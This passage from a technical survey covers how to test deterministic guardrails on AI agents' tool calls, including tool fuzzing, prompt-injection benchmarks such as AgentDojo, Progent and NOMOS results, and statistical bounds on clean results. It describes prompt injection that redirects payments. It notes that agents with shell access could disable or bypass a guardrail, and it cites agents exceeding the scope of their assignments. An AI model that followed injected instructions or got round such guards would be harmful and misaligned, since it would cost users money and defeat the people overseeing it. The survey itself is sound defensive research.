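The 273 servers contain 3,405 tools, so about 10% of the tools had a verified bug. However, ToFu could run only about 1,500 tools in each of three later repeats. If the main results came from a similar number, about 23% of the tools that ran had a verified bug. The servers also aren't a random sample, because each had to install properly and complete at least one call without outside credentials.

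The paper's counts are not fully consistent. The 508 reports combine several rounds of testing, while the three repeats each produced between 427 and 436 reports before manual checking. For one server, the paper lists three bugs but four kinds of bug. The main finding, that many tools accept inputs their descriptions rule out, doesn't depend on the exact total.

The repeats also found different bugs, even though they used the same settings and the same saved output from the language model. Only 342 bugs appeared in all three, so a tool that passes one 60-second run may fail the next.

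The choice of checks strongly affects the results. When Ananto and colleagues turned on all 74 checks for every tool, the number of reports more than doubled. Among tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. But it also found 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed, five of them in a JavaScript server for which the model had chosen a check that works only on Python. With only the 11 permanent checks turned on, reports of improper file access fell from about 100 to none.

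Better access to the tools would have helped ToFu more than a longer time limit. ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within its 60-second limit. Of the servers that other analysis tools flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. Reaching that code can require a valid login or a real record number as well as the right schema.

These tests run real tools, so they can cause damage. During fuzzing, four servers affected the researchers' machine, for example by deleting files outside their workspace or starting processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues cite these incidents as a reason to run such tests in a sandbox.

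### Validation inside a tool and policy code in front of it

ToFu tests the checks that programmers put inside tools. A guardrail usually runs outside the tool, and some systems keep its rules separate from the application. *Cedar* (2024) recommends this separation, with developers writing access rules as policies instead of scattering them through the program.

The ToFu results are a reason for guardrail developers not to trust tool descriptions. If a file tool is described as staying within one folder, a developer might write a guard that allows every call to it. The 64 file-access bugs show that such descriptions are often wrong. The guard should check the path, or the operating system should limit what the tool can open.

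The results don't show how often separate policy code makes mistakes. Ananto and colleagues had no guardrail in front of the tools, and one might have blocked some of the harmful calls. A developer who fuzzes a guardrail also has a better oracle, because a written policy specifies what the guardrail should refuse, whereas ToFu has to infer this from a description meant to help a model use the tool.

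The same method could test a guardrail placed between the fuzzer and the tool. Any forbidden effect from an allowed call would be a false allow. But ToFu tests each call separately, so it would miss two 60-dollar refunds that together exceed the limit. Ananto and colleagues leave sequences of calls to future work.

### How often a fault matters

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input if it reaches new code, regardless of how common that input is in use. If its pool holds one input for each of ten branches, each branch accounts for 10% of the pool, even if real calls take one branch half the time and another once a year. The share of fuzzed inputs that fail therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

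Researchers have fuzzed compilers with artificial source code for years, and their results give an idea of how often such faults matter. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in two major compilers after 72 hours of fuzzing. Only 48 came from source code that compiles, which is closer to what programmers normally write.

In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied 27 bugs that fuzzers had found in a mature compiler, all of which made it produce wrong code without warning. To measure the effect on real software, they compiled 309 packages with and without each bug. Almost half of the bugs changed the compiled code of at least one package, but running the affected packages' test suites produced only two failures.

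Marcozzi and colleagues also tested 18 bugs that came from users or from formal verification, and those caused just one failure, so the results don't show that fuzzing finds unusually trivial bugs. The packages' tests may also have missed some effects, and nobody chose source code to exploit the bugs, as an attacker might.

A developer can check how often a fuzzer's finding matters by looking for similar calls in recorded runs. Suppose the fuzzer finds a crash when a refund amount is sent as text. If 2% of recorded refund calls send the amount that way, the crash needs fixing at once. If none do, the developer still has to ask whether a model could be led to send an amount as text.

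### Starting from a user's request

Milev and colleagues' ToolFuzz addresses that last question. ToFu sends arguments straight to a tool, whereas ToolFuzz gives an agent a user's request and lets the agent write the call.

ToolFuzz looks for requests that cause errors, and it starts by fuzzing the tool alone. In one example, a map search accepts at most 100 characters, so a long list of addresses makes it fail. A language model then writes a request that might lead an agent to enter this input, such as asking it to locate every address on the list. ToolFuzz counts the request only if the agent's own call also makes the tool fail, so each finding shows that a model can produce the failing call.

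Milev and colleagues tested 32 public tools and 35 they wrote themselves, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as the agents. The table compares ToolFuzz's search for such errors with a simpler method, in which a model wrote requests using only the tool's name and documentation.

| Method | Requests tried | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 (30%) | 41 |
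| Requests from documentation alone | 28,824 | 11,326 (39%) | 38 |

The simpler method caused 11 times as many failures but found slightly fewer distinct errors, so the number of failing requests is a poor guide to how many faults a method finds. Neither percentage estimates how often tools fail in use, because the models wrote the requests to cause failures. Current models might also avoid some of the errors these older ones made.

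ToolFuzz also looks for wrong answers. It rewords a request in several ways and checks whether the agent makes the same call and gets the same result each time. A language model then compares the agent's answers with an expected one. This flagged 1,156 requests, but Milev and colleagues found that 534 (46%) were false alarms. A guardrail's tester can avoid many such false alarms if the policy makes the correct decision clear for each call.

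When Ananto and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on their 273 servers, it reported problems in 92. ToFu had also flagged 56 of these but not the other 36, and it had flagged 62 servers that ToolFuzz did not. ToolFuzz tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly from its documentation, while ToFu tests whether the tool resists harmful arguments.

A guardrail developer could use both designs in turn. Direct fuzzing would find false allows quickly, and requests to a live agent would then show which ones can occur in ordinary use, so the developer could fix those first.

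### Generators written by agents

Writing a good generator by hand takes a lot of work, and several recent projects use a language model to do it. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a 2026 survey, notes that one generated artifact can produce many executions, which spreads out the effort of generating it.

Vikram and Padhye gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 the source code of seven Java libraries and up to an hour to write each generator. The agent could run short fuzzing sessions, inspect the inputs and revise its work. Each generator cost about $7.50 to $13 on average, depending on how much guidance the agent received. On four of the seven libraries, the agent's generators reached significantly more branches than generators written by people.

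Coverage guidance made little difference with the agent-written generators. It increased the number of branches reached by at most 2% on average, and the gain was never significant. With the human-written generators, the average gain was 40%, and it was significant for every library. The difference was clearest for a library for compressed files. The human-written generator produced random bytes, so coverage guidance helped a great deal (a 229% gain), while the agent's generator built valid compressed files from the start.

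The agents also made a mistake with a library that processes compiled Java programs. Their generator built the program files byte by byte and reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written one, which used the library's own functions to build them. Vikram and Padhye measured coverage, not bugs found, so the results don't show that agent-written generators find more bugs.

*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) keeps the coverage-guided loop but has a model write the generator. The tool compares two programs that should behave alike, so it could check whether a rewritten guardrail still makes the same decisions as the old one. It first tests the generator on 100 random byte strings. If the generator fails to compile, crashes or produces invalid inputs, the model gets the errors and tries again. Across 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the original program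 fail.

For a guardrail, that low number could be a warning sign. DIFUZZI treats an input as valid only if the original program handles it without failing, so its generator could leave out the text amounts that crash the refund guard, just as Agentic-PBT might. STITCH, a library-fuzzing system described in *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026), poses a similar risk. When an agent judges that a crash came from misusing a library, it changes the specification so that the crash can't happen again.

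## What changes when someone hostile can influence the arguments?

Before refunding a broken lamp, a support agent may read the customer's message, the order record, a courier's report and a page on a supplier's website. People outside the shop wrote much of that text. If it contains instructions aimed at the agent, the model may follow them and write a tool call that nobody at the shop wanted. This attack, called prompt injection, lets an attacker influence the arguments that reach the guardrail without access to the shop's systems.

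Models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a user's input as part of a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the input separately, which is possible because database commands have a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and neither prompting nor training has reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

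### From an average to a worst case

In the earlier example, amounts sent as text cause a false allow on 0.2% of ordinary calls, so 1,000 independent calls have about an 86% chance of including one. An attacker who knows about the fault and can get the model to write the right call can trigger it every time, because a deterministic guard repeats its mistakes. In Li's live trials of command checkers, nearly every known weakness worked once the model had written the exact command. If models ordinarily sent amounts as text only once in a million calls, the average error rate would be very low, but the attacker's call would still go through.

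The average err_D(g) is therefore the wrong measure here. Let R be the set of inputs that an attacker can cause to reach the guardrail. What matters is whether

there is an x in R with g(x) = allow and p(x) ≠ allow

One such input is enough, even if its probability under D is zero.

Nobody knows exactly what R contains, since it depends on what a model can be persuaded to write. A cautious tester assumes it includes every call the tools accept. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) justifies this assumption with a public contest in which all 13 frontier models complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

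Muruaga's own guard forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. In the test, a program inserted the attacker's call into the agent's run after the first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would resist the attack. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. But a gap in the rules that ordinary users might rarely run into can matter a great deal when an attacker is looking for it. On another benchmark, removing a single forbidden combination raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

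Repeated attempts also affect models and guardrails differently. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some targets were much harder to attack than others. A deterministic guardrail that has refused a call will refuse it again unless the state has changed, so an attacker has to find a different call that the guardrail allows, but only has to find it once.

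### Fixed suites and adaptive attackers

Testers usually measure resistance to prompt injection with a fixed suite, a set of attacks written by someone who hadn't seen the defence. An adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and revises the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction.

A guardrail can show a 0% attack success rate on a fixed test suite without blocking anything, because the model may never attempt the call the attacker wants. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. A useful report therefore includes the attack success rate without the guardrail and how often the guardrail refused a forbidden call the agent attempted.

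If the guardrail refuses every forbidden call in the suite, it will keep refusing those exact calls in the same states as long as the code and policy stay the same. That is useful, particularly for checking that an old fault hasn't returned. But we can't use this result to estimate the probability that the next attack will fail, because an attacker doesn't pick attacks at random from the suite.

Defences that look strong on fixed suites have often failed against attacks designed with knowledge of them, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out. Most of that evidence concerns defences that depend on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text. An attacker facing ordinary code instead has to find a fault in it or do harm with calls that it permits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against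 an adaptive attacker, and only a check in application code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, that check only looked for secrets in the model's answers, which is a much narrower job than judging tool calls.

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026), a method for training models to resist injections, tested its model against an automated attacker. The attacker received no useful signal for improving its attempts, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the guard. The guard blocked 23, and the other fell under a limitation that Muruaga had already documented. These tests have the same weakness as other hand-written tests: the person who chose the attacks also designed the defence.

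### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on guardrails under attack comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for most of Kekatos and colleagues' replays. It simulates tools for banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker plants an instruction to send money elsewhere in something the agent reads. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

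*AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and calls its attacks "relatively simple". Muruaga's runs use a newer version of the benchmark with 949 cases. Researchers can add their own attacks, but most published scores come from the fixed ones.

Reported attack success rates can include attacks that the guardrail blocked. For one Slack goal, AgentDojo checks all the calls that the agent issued, even those that a guardrail refused. When Yu and colleagues tested their NOMOS guardrail with Llama-3.3-70B, this goal produced a reported attack success rate of 10.5% on the Slack tasks, although the guardrail had blocked every malicious call in those cases.

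### Progent's results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. The "forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A person can write the rules, or a language model can generate them for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker might control. In both cases, ordinary code decides whether to allow each call.

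The model can also propose new rules partway through a task, after reading tool results that may contain an attack. Write A(P) for the set of calls that a policy P allows. A solver checks whether the proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If P′ allows nothing new, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request.

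Hand-written Progent policies reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 0% with GPT-4o as the agent, and generated policies reduced it to 1.0%. The generated policies also lowered the agent's task completion rate by about three percentage points. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the user's task requires.

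Two other teams later ran Progent with generated policies on smaller models.

| Test | Agent model | AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Generated policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | all four settings | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | banking only | 46.5% | 5.6% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | part of three settings | 25.8% | 4.2% |

Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack on the model that updates the policy. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They suspect that the new wording made the agent itself less likely to follow the injected instructions, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a good defence. On the office tasks, their small agent ignored every injection even without Progent, so those tasks couldn't show whether Progent worked.

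Muruaga's comparison also found no successful attacks on Progent with hand-written policies, this time using a Claude model as the agent. The agent's own resistance to the attacks may have contributed to this result.

### Requests that name no recipient

In Yu and colleagues' test, 16 of 288 attacks on Progent succeeded, all because the user's request did not contain the recipient's account number. Twelve of these occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill (in one of the tasks, to pay it "like last month"). The other four occurred in tasks where the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history.

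A model that writes a policy from such a request has enough information to allow the payment tool, but not to specify whom the agent should pay. If the policy forbids payments, the task fails. If it allows any recipient, the code enforces it correctly and still lets the money go to the attacker. Unit tests of the code would not reveal this fault, because it is in the policy, which doesn't exist until the user makes the request.

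Progent's updates are meant to fill this gap. Once the agent has looked up the recipient with a trusted tool, the model can narrow the rule to that account. In an earlier version of their paper, Shi and colleagues reported that updates cut attack success on the banking tasks from 9.7% to 2.8%. When four other models wrote the policies, however, updates substantially increased attack success across the benchmark, apparently because those models accepted information from the attacker. Yu and colleagues used gemma-4-26B to both write the policies and run the agent, which may explain part of the difference between 5.6% and 1.0%. Testing only the banking tasks may explain some of the rest.

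### Rules about where a value came from

The NOMOS guardrail takes its rules from a written policy for the whole bank, so they don't depend on how a user phrases a request. One rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the transaction history. None of the same 288 attacks achieved the attacker's goal. Across those attacks and a further run with an adaptive attack, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 183 cases, and the guardrail refused every time.

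Three rules were enough to cover the nine attack goals in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Seven of the goals depend on who the recipient is, one on who supplied a new password, and one on whether the user asked for a change at all. Rewording the planted text doesn't affect these rules, because they don't depend on what persuaded the model. This is the best reason to think that a deterministic guardrail avoids part of the problem with fixed suites, since one rule can cover a whole class of attacks that nobody has written yet. The evidence is limited, because Yu and colleagues wrote both the policy document and the guardrail.

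Such a rule depends on identifying where each value came from. The guardrail usually has access only to the inputs and outputs of tools, so it has to infer the origin by comparing values. In two of Yu and colleagues' office cases, the guardrail wrongly treated numbers in the user's list as file identifiers and allowed the agent to delete files the user hadn't chosen. The rule also depends on its approved sources being trustworthy. A user may paste in text that someone else wrote, and false data in an account history can make a stranger look like a known payee, as Kekatos and colleagues' replay experiment showed.

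The rule also permits some harmful payments. In 8 of the 288 cases, the planted text led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history, and the user lost money on payments they hadn't asked for. AgentDojo didn't count these as successful attacks because the money didn't go to the attacker's account. They weren't false allows by the guardrail either, because the policy permits payments to known payees.

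Stricter rules on origin can make an agent much less useful. With no attack present, NOMOS reduced the share of tasks completed from 75.0% to 70.0% for travel and from 90.5% to 14.3% for Slack. Slack tasks often require the agent to act on a name or web address that it found by reading, and the rule can't distinguish a legitimate one from one that an attacker planted. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for such defences. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, but users get tired of approving, and an attacker can try to mislead them too.

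### Checking every call in a small set

A guardrail can also shrink the set of calls it allows until a tester can check all of them. Suppose the shop's guard refuses any refund whose amount isn't a whole number of cents from 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that it limits the total per order to 10,000 cents, and that its decision depends only on the amount and the total already refunded, which is between 0 and 10,000. There are then

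10,000 × 10,001 ≈ 100 million

combinations, and an ordinary computer can try every one. If none produces a false allow, an attacker who controls the amount can't find one among them either. The tester still has to establish that the guard refuses everything outside this set, including amounts sent as text.

When the set is too large to enumerate, a proof can serve the same purpose, as with the verified guardrails described earlier, because it also covers the unlikely calls an attacker would choose. Progent's solver check, for example, guarantees that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. The check does not establish whether the first policy was too broad or whether the user should have approved an expansion.

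Like LEANGUARD's proof, these arguments assume that no consequential call bypasses the guardrail and that both the state and the policy are correct. They also assume that the product runs the code that someone checked. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which people write by hand and often get wrong. Muruaga's theorem has the same condition, and the jump to 39.9% happened when one rule was missing.

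An attacker can still do anything the policy permits, even when the guardrail is correct. If the shop allows refunds of up to 100 dollars per order without approval and has 2,000 refundable orders, an attacker who controls the agent could trigger up to 200,000 dollars in refunds without any false allows. A daily cap on automatic refunds would limit that loss, as long as the guard keeps the running total itself and doesn't take it from the model.

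## What does a clean test result prove?

Suppose the shop runs its support agent behind the refund guard for a month and finds no false allows. That means little if the agent never attempted a forbidden refund, if some refunds bypassed the guard, or if nobody would have recognised a false allow. Calculating how high the error rate could still be makes sense only after the shop has ruled these out.

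### Did the risky call occur?

A report of zero failures should include how many times the agents attempted a forbidden action. Li tested ShellPlan, the strict command checker, in 250 further attack runs with ten models, and no attack succeeded. The agents attempted the attack in only 208 of these runs, so the other 42 didn't test the checker. Without a guardrail, 146 of 250 attacks succeeded.

A guardrail can also change how often an agent acts. In the NOMOS trial by Yu and colleagues, the airline agent's violations fell 78-fold, but it made only a third as many changes to the database, so the share of changes that broke a rule fell 26-fold. The 26-fold drop is the fairer measure of how well the guardrail screens calls, because it accounts for the agent making fewer changes.

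*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in fault-injection tests, in which testers put an error into a tool's response and watch what the agent does with it. Such tests are often used to support claims like "the agent believed false information despite evidence against it". That claim is true only if the agent saw the evidence before it used the information. The study prepared 120 faults in τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, confirmed for each one that an agent could find the evidence in time, and tested five models in a total of 1,191 runs.

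In one type of fault, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the record as it was. An agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, evidence that the report was false never appeared, and in another 27 it appeared only after the agent had relied on the report. Only the remaining 17 runs support the claim that an agent ignored evidence it already had.

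GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of its 30. DeepSeek relied on the false report every time, but this doesn't show that it failed to weigh the evidence, because it hadn't seen the evidence in time. Across the whole study, the timing varied in 11 of 89 groups of runs in which the same model repeated the same case. Even with a well-designed case, a tester therefore has to check whether each run produced the intended situation.

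### Did the guardrail see it?

In one experiment, Li checked this directly by routing the shell commands of an unmodified copy of Codex through ShellPlan and recording every program that started during 23 runs. Each program matched an entry in the logs. Li also repeated the comparison with an empty log to confirm that it would have flagged a missing entry. The experiment did reveal a different kind of gap. Codex itself ran a program from an untrusted project at start-up, before the model had made any call, so no guardrail on tool calls could have stopped it.

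An agent may also be able to remove or bypass a guardrail that runs on the same machine. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a deterministic gate for shell commands, which their company sells. They acknowledge that an agent with shell access could edit the configuration that installs the gate, or use a tool through a route that the gate doesn't cover.

The guardrail must also receive the whole call and the whole state. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested safeguards in which a language model, rather than deterministic code, checks each change to the database. Ordinary code still prepared the model's input, and it kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In the shop tasks, 59.4% of tool results were longer than that. In one run, the order's status came at character 950, so it was cut off and the model rejected a legitimate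 change five times. A deterministic refund guard that reads shortened order records could make the same mistake, and a unit test that supplies the complete record would not reveal it.

### Was the label right?

Im mainly asked whether different ways of scoring an agent agree. Two models attempted 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im scored every run with the benchmark's own check of the final database and with a language model judge that read the conversation. A third method was a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when it didn't.

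When the judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of runs. Of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, the judge passed 92.3%. Scoring a run again therefore won't reveal an error that the judge makes both times.

To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing the scores. They found 11 in which the agent had made a change the policy forbade, and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. The table shows how each method scored these runs. The judges here read the full conversations, whereas those in the main experiment read shortened ones.

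| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own score | 0 | 9 |

The smaller judge would have given almost any guardrail a clean result. The stronger one caught every forbidden change once it had the policy, but it also failed most of the good runs. The simple rule did best, although it depends on knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change. It also doesn't check whether a change was the right one. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the rule missed 29 of them, mostly because an expected change had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

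Both people and automatic methods found it hard to judge policy compliance. The two annotators agreed in 65% of runs at first and in 74% after clarifying the criterion. No automatic method in the main comparison did better than answering "compliant" every time.

Programs that check only the outcome can miss violations along the way. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, found 558 runs that crossed them. Its mechanical check missed 331 of these, which a model judge flagged instead. Searching the recordings for known secret values would have caught only 46 of those 331.

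Detecting that something went wrong in a run is easier than establishing how the agent responded. When He and colleagues compared six automated methods with human labels, one method detected nothing. The other five wrongly flagged between 53% and 91% of the runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information, though each percentage comes from 32 runs or fewer.

### The rule of three

If these checks hold, a clean result sets a limit on the error rate. Let ε be the share of calls on which the guardrail makes a false allow. If the calls are independent, the chance that n of them contain no false allow is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε that makes this chance 5%:

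(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

ε ≈ 3/n

If a guardrail makes no errors in n test calls, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean calls, the error rate could still be about 1%. To get the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 clean calls.

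For small samples, the exact equation is better. Taneja and Weber use it to criticise systems that let an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, because a failure rate as high as 25.9% could plausibly produce ten clean trials. They stress that this figure is an upper bound, not the chance that the next action will fail. They also point out that a human had to approve each action and may have stopped the bad ones, so the record partly reflects the human's judgment.

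Li's result of no false allows in 348 commands has a published bound of 1.09%, slightly above the 0.86% that the rule of three gives. Li used the Wilson interval, whose upper end after n clean trials is

z² / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96, so the bound is 3.84/351.84. It is higher because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, whereas the rule of three leaves 5% at one end. The more familiar interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to exactly zero when there are no failures. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that this implies certainty merely because nothing has happened yet.

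At a million allowed commands a day, an error rate of 1.09% would let through 10,900 forbidden commands a day. Li's sample doesn't suggest that ShellPlan's error rate is that high, but the sample is too small to rule it out. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten forbidden commands a day would get through. For a 95% chance of a day without any, the rate has to be below about 1 in 20 million, and it takes roughly 58 million clean calls to show that.

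The figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting the five Git index updates mentioned earlier as failures raises the upper bound to 3.3%. All 348 commands are ones that ShellPlan allowed, so the bound doesn't apply to the share of forbidden commands that ShellPlan would let through.

Imperfect labels weaken the bound. If the labeller notices only a share s of false allows, a clean result limits s · ε instead of ε, so the bound on ε rises from 3/n to 3/(s · n). ScopeBench's mechanical check caught 227 of 558 violations (41%), which would raise the bound to about 7.4/n. A judge that catches one in 11 forbidden changes would raise it to 33/n.

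To count towards n, calls must also be drawn after the last fix to the guard. A developer who fixes each failure and reruns the same calls will eventually see no failures, even if other faults remain. When each tool has its own 95% bound, each bound can be too low up to 5% of the time, so a developer with 100 tools might have about five whose true error rates are above their bounds.

### Calls from the same run

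Calls from one agent run tend to resemble each other because they come from the same task and model. For example, every command may start with a directory change. A second call from the same run therefore adds less information than a call from a new run.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. If each run contributes m calls, and the correlation between the outcomes of two calls in the same run is ρ, then

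design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a tester has 3,000 clean calls from 60 runs of 50 calls each, and the correlation between calls in the same run, ρ, is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the calls provide about as much information as 3,000/10.8 ≈ 278 independent ones. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent calls would give. If ρ were 1, the effective sample size would be 60, and the bound would be about 5%.

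Im's data show that a design effect this large is realistic. The 2,160 runs are 24 attempts at each of 90 tasks, so the clusters here are tasks, not runs. Im allowed for this clustering and got a 95% interval of 49.6% to 62.7% for agreement between the judge and the benchmark. Treating the runs as independent would give about 54% to 58%. The correct interval is about three times as wide, so the design effect is nearly 10.

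A clean result can't be used to estimate ρ because it contains no failures to correlate. The tester has to assume a value or borrow one from a related outcome, such as false blocks. Resampling whole runs, the usual remedy for clustered data, doesn't help either, because every resample of a clean dataset is also clean and the interval again shrinks to zero. He et al. caution that such intervals describe only the cases observed.

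Li's 348 commands came from 44 runs, about eight per run. If the correlation between commands in the same run (ρ) were 0.2, the Wilson upper bound would rise from 1.09% to about 2.6%. The runs aren't fully independent either, because they come from only 12 software projects. Li also calculated the bound for smaller sets of commands, selected by stricter tests of whether the rebuilt environment had behaved like the original up to that point. The strictest set had 58 commands and a bound of 6.21%.

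Other clean results may have the same weakness. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack cases with a deterministic policy gate. This gives a Wilson upper bound of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. The benchmark has 130 scenarios but 390 completed results, so each scenario apparently ran three times. If the three results for a scenario always matched, the 240 cases would count as only 80 independent ones, and the bound would be 4.6%.

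AI developers' own reports can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that several developers had published. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can serve as n in the rule of three. A "0%" without a denominator is worse, since it may be rounded.

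### Sampling the unusual calls more often

Few developers can label 300,000 calls, so they may want to focus on calls more likely to go wrong. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the calls into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by each group's share of real use. Im chose the 120 hand-labelled runs this way, with extra attention to those on which the scoring methods disagreed.

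Suppose 98% of the shop's refund calls are ordinary and 2% are unusual, for example because the amount is text or the call follows a refusal. A tester labels 1,000 calls from each group and finds no false allows among the ordinary calls and five among the unusual ones. The estimated error rate is

0.98 × 0/1,000 + 0.02 × 5/1,000 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If that is the true rate, a plain random sample of 2,000 calls would have had an 82% chance of containing no false allow at all.

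Stratified sampling finds rare faults, but it doesn't automatically lower the upper bound on the overall error rate. The 1,000 clean ordinary calls can't rule out an error rate of 0.3% in that group, which makes up nearly all real use. An unstratified sample of 2,000 clean calls would have lowered the upper bound to 0.15%.

A developer can get around this by checking the ordinary group exhaustively or with a proof, as the last section described for refunds in whole cents. The developer then has to sample only the other 2% of calls. After n clean calls from that 2%, the overall bound is 0.02 × 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes 6,000 labelled calls instead of 300,000.

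Importance sampling, which an earlier section used to reweight tests with text amounts, applies the same weighting to individual inputs. Both methods assume that the tests cover every kind of call in use and that the tester knows each kind's real share of use. If unusual calls make up 4% of use rather than 2%, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is half what it should be. A single failure with a large weight can also dominate the estimate. One false allow among the 1,000 ordinary calls would have raised it elevenfold.

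### Estimating what a fuzzer has not yet found

Fuzzing can produce millions of calls without a failure. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology to estimate how much such a campaign has missed. Ecologists who survey insects in a forest can estimate how many species they haven't seen from the number they have seen only once. For a fuzzer, a "species" is a kind of behaviour, such as a path through the guardrail's code. If f₁ paths have occurred exactly once in n inputs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

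U = f₁/n

Suppose a fuzzer sends the refund guard a million calls without a false allow, and 40 paths occur exactly once. Then U is 40/1,000,000, so about one call in 25,000 still takes a new path. Böhme shows that U is also an upper limit on the chance of a failure. If no failure has occurred, every input that would cause one belongs to a kind that the fuzzer hasn't produced, so failures can't be more common than all unseen kinds combined.

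If the same million calls are independent draws, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 3 in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue. If that estimate is still high, the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour, and running it longer will probably be worthwhile.

The estimate assumes that the chance of producing each kind of input stays the same. Coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption because they learn from earlier inputs. Böhme tested a widely used one on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates still improved with more inputs. The estimate also covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and failures its monitors can detect. It estimates the rate in real use only if the fuzzer draws its inputs from the operational distribution.

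Researchers are still studying how reliable such estimates are. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes ways to test related formulas that estimate how much code a fuzzer could ever reach.

### Forecasting rare calls

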